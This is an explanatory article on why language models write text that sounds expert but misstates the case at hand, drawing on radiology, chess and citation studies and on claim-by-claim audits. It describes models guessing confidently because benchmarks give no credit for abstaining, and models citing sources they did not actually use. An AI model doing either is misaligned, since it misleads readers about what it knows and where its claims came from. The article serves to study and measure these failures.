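# Expert-sounding text and the facts of the case: how language models match a field's style without matching the input

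## What register and grounding are, and how they come apart

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. People now use them to draft radiology reports, legal filings and chess commentary. The drafts tend to have the vocabulary, layout and tone of professional work, but their details may not match the scan, lawsuit or game in question. Researchers study this gap under several names, the most familiar being "hallucination", and measure it by comparing the statements in a text with a record of the case.

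### A chess comment, checked

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) examine a comment that opens "Qe4 centralizes the queen and creates a dual threat" in *Hallucinations on the Board*, a study of machine-written chess commentary. The two threats are an attack on a bishop on b4 and an invasion along the e-file. In chess notation, a letter names a column of the board (a file) and a number names a row, so "Qe4" means the queen moves to e4, one of the four central squares. A queen moves any distance in a straight line along a row, file or diagonal, but cannot pass through another piece.

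The queen moved to e4 from b1, at the edge of the board, so the move does centralize it. But the queen does not attack the bishop on b4. The two squares are on the same row, and a program that reads the board finds that the queen can't reach b4, so a piece must stand between them on d4 or c4. A pawn on e5, directly in front of the queen, also blocks it along the e-file.

Splitting a text like this yields atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check individually. The text's factual precision is the share of its checkable claims that are true of the case, here one third. A reader without a board can't tell from the wording that the other two claims are false, because annotators do write about dual threats and open files.

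### Register, case and language prior

Register is the vocabulary, phrasing, structure and tone that mark writing as belonging to a field. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows corpus linguists in tying register to the situation of use: the purpose, audience, medium and conditions of production. Each situation favours certain features of grammar and vocabulary, and the study counts 67 of them. It compares human writing with the output of seven open models in five kinds of English, including news reports, how-to articles and the introductions of academic papers. Every model deviated measurably from the human writers, and bigger models were not reliably closer, so models approximate a register rather than reproduce it. None of the 67 features measures whether a statement is true. A collection of chess comments could match human comments on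 all of them and still name the wrong square for half the bishops.

Fluency measures how well a text reads, regardless of whether it is true. It overlaps with register, but a chatty sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong register for a radiology report.

A case is the particular thing a text is about, such as one patient's scan, one lawsuit or one chess position. The case record is whatever establishes the facts of the case and lets us check the text against them, such as the image, document, transcript, data table or board. Chess is unusually easy to check because a program can determine whether a queen attacks a square. In radiology, the usual check compares a machine's report with a radiologist's report rather than with the image itself. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *RadMatch*, a scoring method of this kind, may count a finding as unsupported when it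 is real but the radiologist left it out.

A case-specific reference is a statement that names or describes something in this case and could be false of another. For example, "The queen attacks the bishop on b4" is a case-specific reference, whereas "A queen is strong in the centre" applies equally to any other game.

The language prior is what a model would predict for a given kind of text before using the specific input. After "the heart is", a model trained on thousands of chest reports will favour "normal in size" whatever the image shows. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, treats the prior as reliance on memorized text patterns and notes that there is no gold-standard way to measure it.

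### Match and input dependence

Grounding has two parts. A statement matches if it is true of the case record. It is input-dependent if the model would not have written it had the input made it false. An irrelevant change to the input, such as brightening a scan, should not alter what the model writes.

A statement can match the facts of the case without depending on the input. Suppose a model writes "no fracture" for every scan, and 95 out of 100 patients have no fracture. The model is right about those 95 patients without using any of their scans.

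Corbière and colleagues wrote a fixed report of only normal findings for each of several scan collections, and scored it as though a model had produced it for every patient. A text like this, written without access to the case, is an input-free baseline. On IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, the fixed report had 0.38 clinically significant errors per patient, and the best model had 0.37. On a collection of abdominal CT scans, which show more abnormalities, the fixed report had 5.34. A low error count on IU-Xray is therefore almost no evidence that a model used the image.

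The same study gives a rough measure of how much a model's output depends on its input. CT-CHAT, a model for chest CT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. For another model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. A reader therefore learns very little about the patient from a CT-CHAT report of atelectasis, even when the report is correct.

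A statement can also depend on the input without matching it. For example, a model might report fluid around the right lung because the scan shows fluid around the left one. The report is wrong about the side, but it still depends on the scan, since the model would not have mentioned fluid if the scan had shown none.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures this distinction. Models will answer questions about images they haven't been given, so the test first records a model's answer without the image (its blind answer) and then asks again with the image. The prior adherence rate is how often the model sticks to its blind answer, counted only over questions where that answer was wrong. Questions where it was right are excluded because a correct answer with the image could have come from either the image or the prior.

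Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, arrive at nearly the same pair of conditions by studying citations. In the systems they study, a model receives retrieved documents and answers with references. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example about the capital of Germany, the reader sees the same answer and citation whether the model took "Berlin" from the document or knew it from training and then attached a document that happened to agree. They call the second case post-rationalization.

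Anyone with the text and the case record can therefore, in principle, check whether the two match. Checking input dependence also requires either another run with a changed or missing input or some view of the model's internal workings.

### The forms a failure takes

The clearest failure is naming something that isn't in the case. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of the CT studies in one of Corbière and colleagues' test collections. The rate was 86% among studies where the radiologist's report described a prostate, meaning the patient was male. Often the model also misses something that is there. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes an image of a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower end of the tube from kidney to bladder. GPT-5 missed the ballooning and confidently reported multiple cysts. Invented court decisions and journal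 articles are the same kind of failure, but readers can spot them fairly easily by looking them up.

Errors are harder to notice when a text names something real but places or describes it wrongly, as with the fluid on the wrong side. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), another method for scoring chest X-ray reports, distinguishes eight kinds of error about a finding that is present: location, severity, shape, measurements, certainty, change over time, and diagnoses that go too far or not far enough. Not all of these errors count as serious. Naming the wrong lung is significant, while writing "apical" for "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. For a lung nodule under 6 mm, a measurement has to be off by more than 2 mm before it counts. Whether a description matches is therefore partly a matter of degree, and the cut-offs come from clinical practice rather than from the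 text.

A text can also cite a real source for a claim the source does not make. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still available. Inserting words this way moved about one citation in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions and one in eleven on a third. Because the researchers planted the words, these figures are better read as one small model's susceptibility to the manipulation than as the rate of unfaithful citation, as Khan and Bhuyan describe them.

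Some sentences fit any case. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found that models for chest CT converge on a handful of stock reports, a pattern they call template collapse. One of these models, SAMF, had the highest ROUGE-L score of the five systems compared, meaning its reports shared the longest word sequences with those written by humans. But it detected none of the conditions in the rarest quarter of the list. Its reports were only as varied as if they had used 271 two-word phrases equally often, compared with 2,402 for the radiologists' reports. A claim-by-claim check can register a stock sentence like "the lungs are clear" as an error when it is false, but it will miss one like "clinical correlation is advised," which can hardly be false.

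### Accurate text in the wrong register

The reverse failure, text that is accurate but inappropriate, also occurs. In *Texts can be accurate but still not appropriate*, Reiter describes showing a family doctor answers from Med-PaLM, a Google medical model. One answer, on how to tell whether ear pain is serious, listed infections and earwax, then brain tumour and stroke. The answer was accurate, but the doctor said she would never mention the last two in that context because it would frighten patients, in the vast majority of cases for no reason. A panel of clinicians had rated the model's answers on 12 criteria, but the published evaluation did not mention this problem.

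This is one doctor's view of one text, but it is plausible. Doctors commonly list all the conditions that might explain a symptom when they write for other doctors, but this reader was a patient. Another of Reiter's examples is more about which facts to include than about register. Tesla's shares had quadrupled in three years but lost two-thirds of their value in the last of those years. A report that gave only one of those facts would be accurate but would mislead its reader.

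### Hallucination, faithfulness and stricter grounding

Researchers already have terms for much of this distinction, but they use them inconsistently. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives the common division between faithfulness, which is consistency with a given source, and factuality, which is truth about the world. If a hospital letter contains a wrong dose, a summary that copies it is faithful but false, while one that corrects it without saying so is factual but unfaithful. Match is close to faithfulness in this sense, with the case record as the source. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring that the source had an effect on the output.

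The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are even less settled. Usually, a hallucination is called intrinsic if a checker can detect it from the input and output alone, and extrinsic if detecting it requires outside information. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead reserves "extrinsic" for failures to recall what was in the training data. It objects, with some justification, that the division between faithfulness and factuality confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the field is still working out its categories. Two hallucination rates may therefore not measure the same thing, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

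"Grounding" has several meanings as well. In robotics it is the translation of instructions into actions, and in computer vision the linking of words to regions of an image. For text, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, propose a strict definition: a model must use all the necessary knowledge in its input and must stay within it. Let *C* be the set of supplied documents, *C*<sub>G</sub> the atomic facts in them that the question requires, *P* the response, and *P*<sub>A</sub> the atomic facts in the response. The model is truly grounded when

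- every fact in *C*<sub>G</sub> appears in *P*, and
- for every fact in *P*<sub>A</sub>, some document in *C* contains it.

Their example is an application from a student in Seoul who has appeared in a magazine and has 100,000 followers on Instagram. A summary that leaves out the magazine breaks the requirement to use what is needed. If it adds a YouTube channel because popular Instagram users tend to have one, it breaks the requirement to stay within the input. Looser tests, which check only whether the response contains the expected answer or whether some document supports it, can miss both faults.

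This standard is stricter than match with input dependence in one respect, because it requires completeness. A text can be true throughout and still omit what matters. Hebbar and colleagues reproduce a fluent chess comment on a queen check. Each of its statements is defensible, but it never mentions the rook sacrifice that wins the opponent's queen.

The formal conditions are weaker in another respect. They compare the response only with the documents, so a model that ignored the documents and answered from memory would pass whenever its memory agreed with them. To address this, Lee and colleagues had annotators rewrite well-known facts in some of the documents. For instance, a machine gun of the Chinese army became a French one, and the right answer to a question changed from yes to no. A model that answers that question from memory gets it wrong.

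### Four texts about one case

The table below uses an invented case, an X-ray of a left wrist after a fall. The radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, is cracked near the wrist, but the broken ends are still in line and everything else is normal. The right-hand column gives what the same system would write about a second patient, whose left wrist is intact. Comparing the columns shows whether a report depends on the X-ray. The fluent, ungrounded report would be correct for the second patient.

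| | Text about the cracked wrist | Text from the same system about an intact wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, grounded | "Undisplaced fracture of the distal left radius. Normal carpal alignment." | "No fracture of the left wrist. Normal carpal alignment." |
| Fluent, ungrounded | "No acute fracture or dislocation. Normal joint spaces." | The same words |
| Clumsy, grounded | "Left wrist, thumb side arm bone has crack by the hand, bits not moved." | "Left wrist, is no crack in bones." |
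| Clumsy, ungrounded | "Wrist bones all ok, no break in there is." | The same words |

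## Theory: why training teaches the style more easily than the particulars

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training it does this for text that people have already written, so the actual next token is known. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token given a probability of 82% has a loss of 0.2 nats, and one given 14% has a loss of 2.0. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss.

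The standard training loss weights every token equally. In a report of a fracture at L4, a vertebra in the lower back, "L4" counts no more than the word "at".

### What the input adds to each prediction

Let *x* be the input, such as a scan, *h* the report so far, and *w* the next token. Then

log *p*(*w* | *h*, *x*) = log *p*(*w* | *h*) + [log *p*(*w* | *h*, *x*) − log *p*(*w* | *h*)]

The equation is an identity, since the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it separates two things a model can learn. The first term is the language prior. The term in brackets, or input term, is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the input, which is how much the input raises or lowers the token's log-probability.

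The input term is close to zero for conventional wording. After "there is no evidence", the next word is almost certainly "of", whether or not the model has the scan. The term is large for a vertebral level or the name of a court decision, because many candidates fit the field's conventions and only the facts of the case determine which one is correct.

The input term can also be negative. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) compares each token's probability under the real image with its probability under an image that is almost entirely noise. Some tokens are clearly more likely under the noise, and if a model writes one anyway, the prior has outweighed the image.

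Looking at one token's probability can miss part of the image's effect, because the image may change the probabilities of the alternatives without changing that token's. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore compares all the next-token probabilities under the real image with those under an altered one. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the input term over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probability with the real image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) shows that this divergence, averaged over images, equals the information the image adds at that point in the text.

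Only a few of a report's tokens seem to carry much of this information. According to *SURE-Med* (2025), key diagnostic sentences make up only a small fraction of a radiology report. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) hid the 10% of tokens that its method ranked most important in 10,000 generated reports. The diagnostic labels changed at a rate of 32.7%, compared with 16.4% when the hidden tokens were chosen at random. This suggests that diagnostic information is concentrated in certain words but also present in others.

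### A worked example

In an invented example, a report has 100 tokens. Of these, 92 are conventional, and the model's loss on each is 0.2 nats whether or not it uses the case. The other 8 depend on the case, and the loss on each is 2.0 nats if the model doesn't use the case and 0.3 if it does. Training starts from a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token.

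| Loss in nats | 92 conventional tokens | 8 case-bearing tokens | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 995.4 | 86.6 | 1,082.0 |
| Conventions learned, case unused | 18.4 | 16.0 | 34.4 |
| Conventions learned, case used | 18.4 | 2.4 | 20.8 |

The last row improves on the first by about 1,061 nats, of which 13.6, or 1.3%, come from using the case. A model could get almost all of the improvement without using any scan.

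Models can also learn to use the case, and stronger ones do. The 1.3% is small partly because the comparison starts from a uniform guess, which any model improves on early in training. Once a model has learned the conventions, it has 34.4 nats of loss left, and using the case would remove about 40% of that, so training still favors learning to use it. The example explains why models learn the conventions first, and why a model with too little data, or too poor a reading of the image, can stop at a stage where its reports already sound right.

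Studies of text-only models fit this order. The 2023 survey *Language Model Behavior* reports that models learn facts more slowly than syntax. A model's accuracy on a factual question also rises with the number of related documents in its training text, and falls if researchers remove those documents.

The input may also matter less as a text gets longer. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) measured how much next-token predictions changed when the image was removed partway through an answer, and the effect declined sharply as the answer grew. Some of this decline is harmless, because the text so far may already describe what the image showed. But if that description is wrong, the model is relying on its own mistake.

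### Errors that remain in a well-fitted model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will make some errors even if it fits error-free training text well. They connect writing a valid answer with the apparently easier task of recognizing one.

They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. They then set up a yes-or-no test in which half the items are valid training texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

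err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the Is-It-Valid (IIV) test. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their share of the training text.

The reasoning is short. The test can go wrong in two ways:

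- It accepts an error. This happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability with which the model generates them.
- It rejects a valid text. This means the model has given too little probability to real text, and the missing probability must be somewhere else. Apart from the small amounts covered by |*V*|/|*E*| and δ, it has gone to errors.

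The factor of two comes from each kind of item making up half the test. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors, but only by fitting the training text badly.

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model right after this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the proportion of things seen once to estimate how much is still unseen.

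Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday in day-month format and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong, but they all had the right format, which recurs throughout the training text.

The second half of the argument concerns the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points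 for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% confident.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A radiology model receives the scan as input, so it doesn't have to recall the patient from training. The part of the argument about facts seen once therefore doesn't apply. That result assumes that the right answers are random and independent from prompt to prompt, so a model can only recall them. The findings are new with each scan, but the scan largely determines them.

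The general bound still applies, since Kalai and colleagues prove it for models that respond to prompts. A model that can't tell a valid report of this scan from an invalid one will write invalid ones. Here the cause is what they call a poor model, one that can't represent the task or is badly fitted to it. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains everything needed, yet DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. One likely obstacle is that the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A better model can therefore overcome this kind of limit, but better reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

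If a benchmark for scan reading gives no credit for answering "the image does not show this", tuning a model to that benchmark rewards guessing, so the model is likely to name a finding anyway.

Some theories of hallucination can't represent a mismatch between a model's output and its input. *Innovation* (2026) describes the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts and defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. "No fracture" appears in many radiology reports, so it would never count as a hallucination for a model trained on them, even if the patient's wrist was broken.

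### Training texts that say more than their inputs support

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors. This assumption often fails for text about cases, because the writer knew something that is missing from the model's input.

Radiologists routinely compare a scan with earlier ones and write that a finding is "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". These comparisons were true in the original reports, but many models train on the reports with only the current scan as input. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how such models learn to copy the comparisons. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) shows examples from three systems.

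Fitting the training text better does not stop a model from inventing earlier scans. Suppose that 40% of radiologists' reports on scans like the present one call the heart "unchanged", which implies a comparison with an earlier scan. The prediction with the lowest expected loss then gives "unchanged" a probability of 40%. A perfectly trained model that sees only the present scan would therefore refer to an earlier one as often as radiologists do.

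There is good evidence that the training texts are the cause. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to earlier reports in 43.0% of the reports its model generated, although the model had received no earlier reports. Deleting sentences with such references from the training reports and retraining the model cut the references by 99.8%.

Comparisons with earlier scans are hard to separate from ordinary radiological vocabulary. One example from *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) is "Heart size and mediastinum are stable" (the mediastinum is the space between the lungs). "Stable" is a standard word in radiology reports, but it also implies a comparison with another scan. The study sorts report lines by whether they contain no comparison, some comparison, or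 only comparison, with special instructions for 37 terms that commonly appear in comparisons.

The same thing happens outside medicine. In an example from *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), the input gives a person's profession but not their nationality, and the human-written biography begins by calling the person "a french writer". A model with access to the input puts most of its probability on "writer", so it gives "french" a lower probability than a model without the input does. The input term for "french" is therefore negative, and the study uses negative values to find unsupported words in training texts. If these words are left in, a model learns to state a nationality in a biography whether or not the input gives one.

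### Imitating a stronger model's answers

In early 2023 several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by imitation tuning, which means further training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Some reported results close to ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested what this process transfers to the weaker model.

They tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. The style transferred well. Before tuning, Meta's LLaMA model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Tuning raised this to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the answers before tuning and 98% after.

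Factual accuracy, however, fell on Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. The 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This is a concern because developers also train models on human approval.

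The division into two terms would predict roughly this. ChatGPT's habits of layout and tone appear in every answer it gives, so a model can learn them from a modest amount of data, but a given fact may appear in one answer or in none.

Some of the drop may be due to format, however, because the benchmark requires an exact match and the models had just learned to answer conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between the tuning data and the benchmarks. When they instead tuned on about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the larger model's score rose to 27%. Format may explain part of that gain too, though they read it as a sign that narrow imitation works. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

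The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used small models and simple tuning. It also measured recall, since the questions came without a document to consult. The results show that style can improve while remembered knowledge doesn't, but they don't show whether an imitation model would misread a case it was given.

### Whether form alone can yield meaning

A more radical explanation is that models trained on text don't learn what any of it is about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language. The training text contains only the expressions,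 which isn't enough to learn the relation from.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, where replies mostly just have to be coherent. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

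The catapult reply is a good example of register without a case. It would suit any invention, and A supplies the meaning herself.

The argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, though people sometimes read it more broadly. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form combined with other information, to the extent that this information reflects what speakers intend. A radiology model trained on scans paired with reports has such information, so its false reports need another explanation, such as those above.

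In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study learners that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value, as when a programmer writes a test that `x == 3`. Such a learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. But there are languages for which no program can do this when values change with context. Case-specific references do change with context, since "the bishop" refers to a different piece in every game. However, the theorem covers only contexts that appear in the text, and Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language.

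Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how well any listener could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. With *M* for the meaning, *U* for the utterance and *C* for the context, the remaining uncertainty is

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even in context. The second is ambiguity that only the context can resolve, and it sets a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of text can raise. The test used Chinese television subtitles, where speakers often drop pronouns that viewers can work out from the scene. The calculated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that uses the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and the six models tested did little better. For reports on cases, this kind of ceiling matters when the deciding fact is missing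 from the input, as with the earlier scan, but it doesn't excuse errors when the input includes that fact.

### Replies, and what could settle the matter

In a 2022 survey of people working on language technology, cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

One reply is that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), point out that a model that has learned that people put postage stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of what a stamp is. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this reply even for a word like "and", whose meaning seems to come entirely from its role in reasoning.

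We can talk about people we have never met because our words for them have a history of use in our community. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that this may be enough for a language model's words to refer as well, since the text it trains on has the same history.

A third group wants to look inside the models before deciding. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map text-only models' representations of words onto vision models' representations accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This bears directly on Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, although the researchers had to supply the map, which the octopus doesn't have.

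Whether evidence can decide between these positions depends on which claim is at issue. If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, no behaviour of a text-only system counts against Bender and Koller. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that, under this definition, a translation system that had built a rich internal model of the world from language alone would still be working without meaning.

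Bender and Koller also make the empirical prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their own scenarios aren't sensitive enough. GPT-2 answered the plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!", but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) observes that later models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Plausible replies are weak evidence of understanding, since a good command of the register would produce them too. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* adds that the scenarios were meant as illustrations, and that failures can also mislead, because a model trained to continue web text may be able to solve a sum but produce a likely continuation instead of the answer.

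A better test would describe a new situation in which the standard advice is wrong, instruct the model clearly, and then change one relevant detail. The testable claim would be weakened if text-only models reliably changed their answers in the right way, and strengthened if they kept failing as they grew and were trained on more text. Evidence from inside a model would also help, such as finding that a model trained only on written chess moves represents the state of the board internally and uses that representation. This would favour the view that meaning lies in relations between concepts, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks meaning requires contact with an actual board.

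Accuracy tests can't settle Mandelkern and Linzen's question of whether a model's words refer to anything, because words in a false sentence can still refer. In the earlier chess example, "The queen attacks the bishop on b4" is wrong about the position because "the queen" and "the bishop" refer to pieces on that board. If the model's words mean nothing by themselves, the reader supplies the meaning, and the comment is just as wrong.

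## Audits that check a text claim by claim against its case

Theory gives reasons to expect fluent text to get details of the case wrong, but it doesn't predict how often. Researchers measure the error rate with audits that split each text into small claims and compare every claim with the case record. According to *TriQua* (2026), which proposes one such method, a 2023 system called FActScore pioneered this approach for language models. FActScore splits machine-written biographies into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia.

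### The procedure and its formulas

An audit has five steps:

1. Fix the case record. The auditor decides what settles the facts, such as a table of game statistics, or a chess position together with the move played.
2. Split the text into atomic claims, and give each one the context it needs. Nobody can check "He led all scorers" without knowing who "he" is and which game it was.
3. Set aside claims that the record can't settle, such as opinions.
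4. Verify the rest.
5. Score correctness and coverage separately. Coverage is how much of what matters the text includes.

A claim often contains several facts, so some audits split it again into sub-claims. Suppose a text has *n* checkable claims, and every part of *c* of them is true. Together the claims contain *s* sub-claims, of which *f* are false. An expert has listed *k* key points about the case, and the text covers *m* of them. Then

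- sub-claim error rate = *f* / *s*
- factual precision = *c* / *n*
- recall = *m* / *k*

In an invented basketball game, Northfield beat Harbour 98–91 after trailing by 15 points at half-time. Reyes had 27 points and 11 rebounds for Northfield, and his teammate Cole had 14 points. Adams scored 31 for Harbour. A model writes: "Northfield beat Harbour 98–91. Reyes had 27 points and 12 rebounds. He led all scorers. Cole added 14 for Northfield. It was a statement win."

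| Claim, with context restored | Sub-claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield beat Harbour 98–91 | Northfield won: true. The score was 98–91: true | Correct |
| Reyes had 27 points and 12 rebounds | 27 points: true. 12 rebounds: false | Incorrect |
| Reyes led all scorers in this game | False, since Adams had 31 | Incorrect |
| Cole scored 14 points for Northfield | 14 points: true. For Northfield: true | Correct |
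| It was a statement win | None that the record can settle | Set aside |

Two of the seven sub-claims are false, so the sub-claim error rate is 29%. Two of the four checkable claims are correct, so factual precision is 50%. If the expert's key points are Northfield's win, its comeback and Adams's 31 points in defeat, the text covers only the win, so recall is 33%.

These figures depend on how finely the auditor splits the text. If each of the seven sub-claims counted as a separate claim, precision for the same text would be 71%. Two precision scores are therefore comparable only if the audits split texts in the same way. There may be no single best way to split a text. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on repairing bad splits, cites earlier work in which the best level of detail depended on the system that verified the claims.

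Language models now do most of the splitting of texts into claims, and they seem to do it well on encyclopedic text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misreported the text, 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences, and the model had missed three claims.

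Context is harder to restore in chess, where it is often a sequence of moves. One comment in Hebbar and colleagues' study explains a knight's capture on d7, then says that after another knight moves to h5, White can take a bishop. If splitting the comment into claims drops the capture on d7, the checker tests the claim about the bishop against the wrong position. Some systems restore context in a separate step after splitting, while others, including *TriQua*, do both at once.

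Precision alone also favors short texts, since "Northfield won" would score 100%. Recall corrects for this, but measuring it requires deciding what a good text should cover. *TriQua* leaves recall out because that decision adds subjectivity. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores both and weights recall by the importance of each fact, so omitting Northfield's comeback should lower the score more than omitting Cole's 14 points.

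### Origins in basketball summaries

The method is older than today's language models. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush trained neural networks to write summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. A separate program then extracted statements from the networks' text, such as how many points a player scored, and compared them with the table. It also compared them with the statements in a human-written summary of the same game, to see whether the network had picked the same facts. This gave separate scores for correctness and choice of content. The networks wrote fluently but fell well short of the human summaries, and a program that filled in fixed templates beat them on some measures.

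An extraction program can misread a sentence, and it recognizes only the kinds of fact it has learned to extract. Thomson and Reiter, in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-to-Text Systems* (2020), had people mark the errors instead. The categories were wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, misleading context, statements the annotators couldn't check, and other errors.

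The category for misleading context covers errors that an audit can miss when it splits a text into separate claims. Suppose a summary of the invented game names Northfield's top scorer and continues, "Adams added 31." Adams scored 31, so the claim passes on its own. But anyone reading the two sentences together would wrongly think that Adams played for Northfield.

### Overall ratings of chess comments

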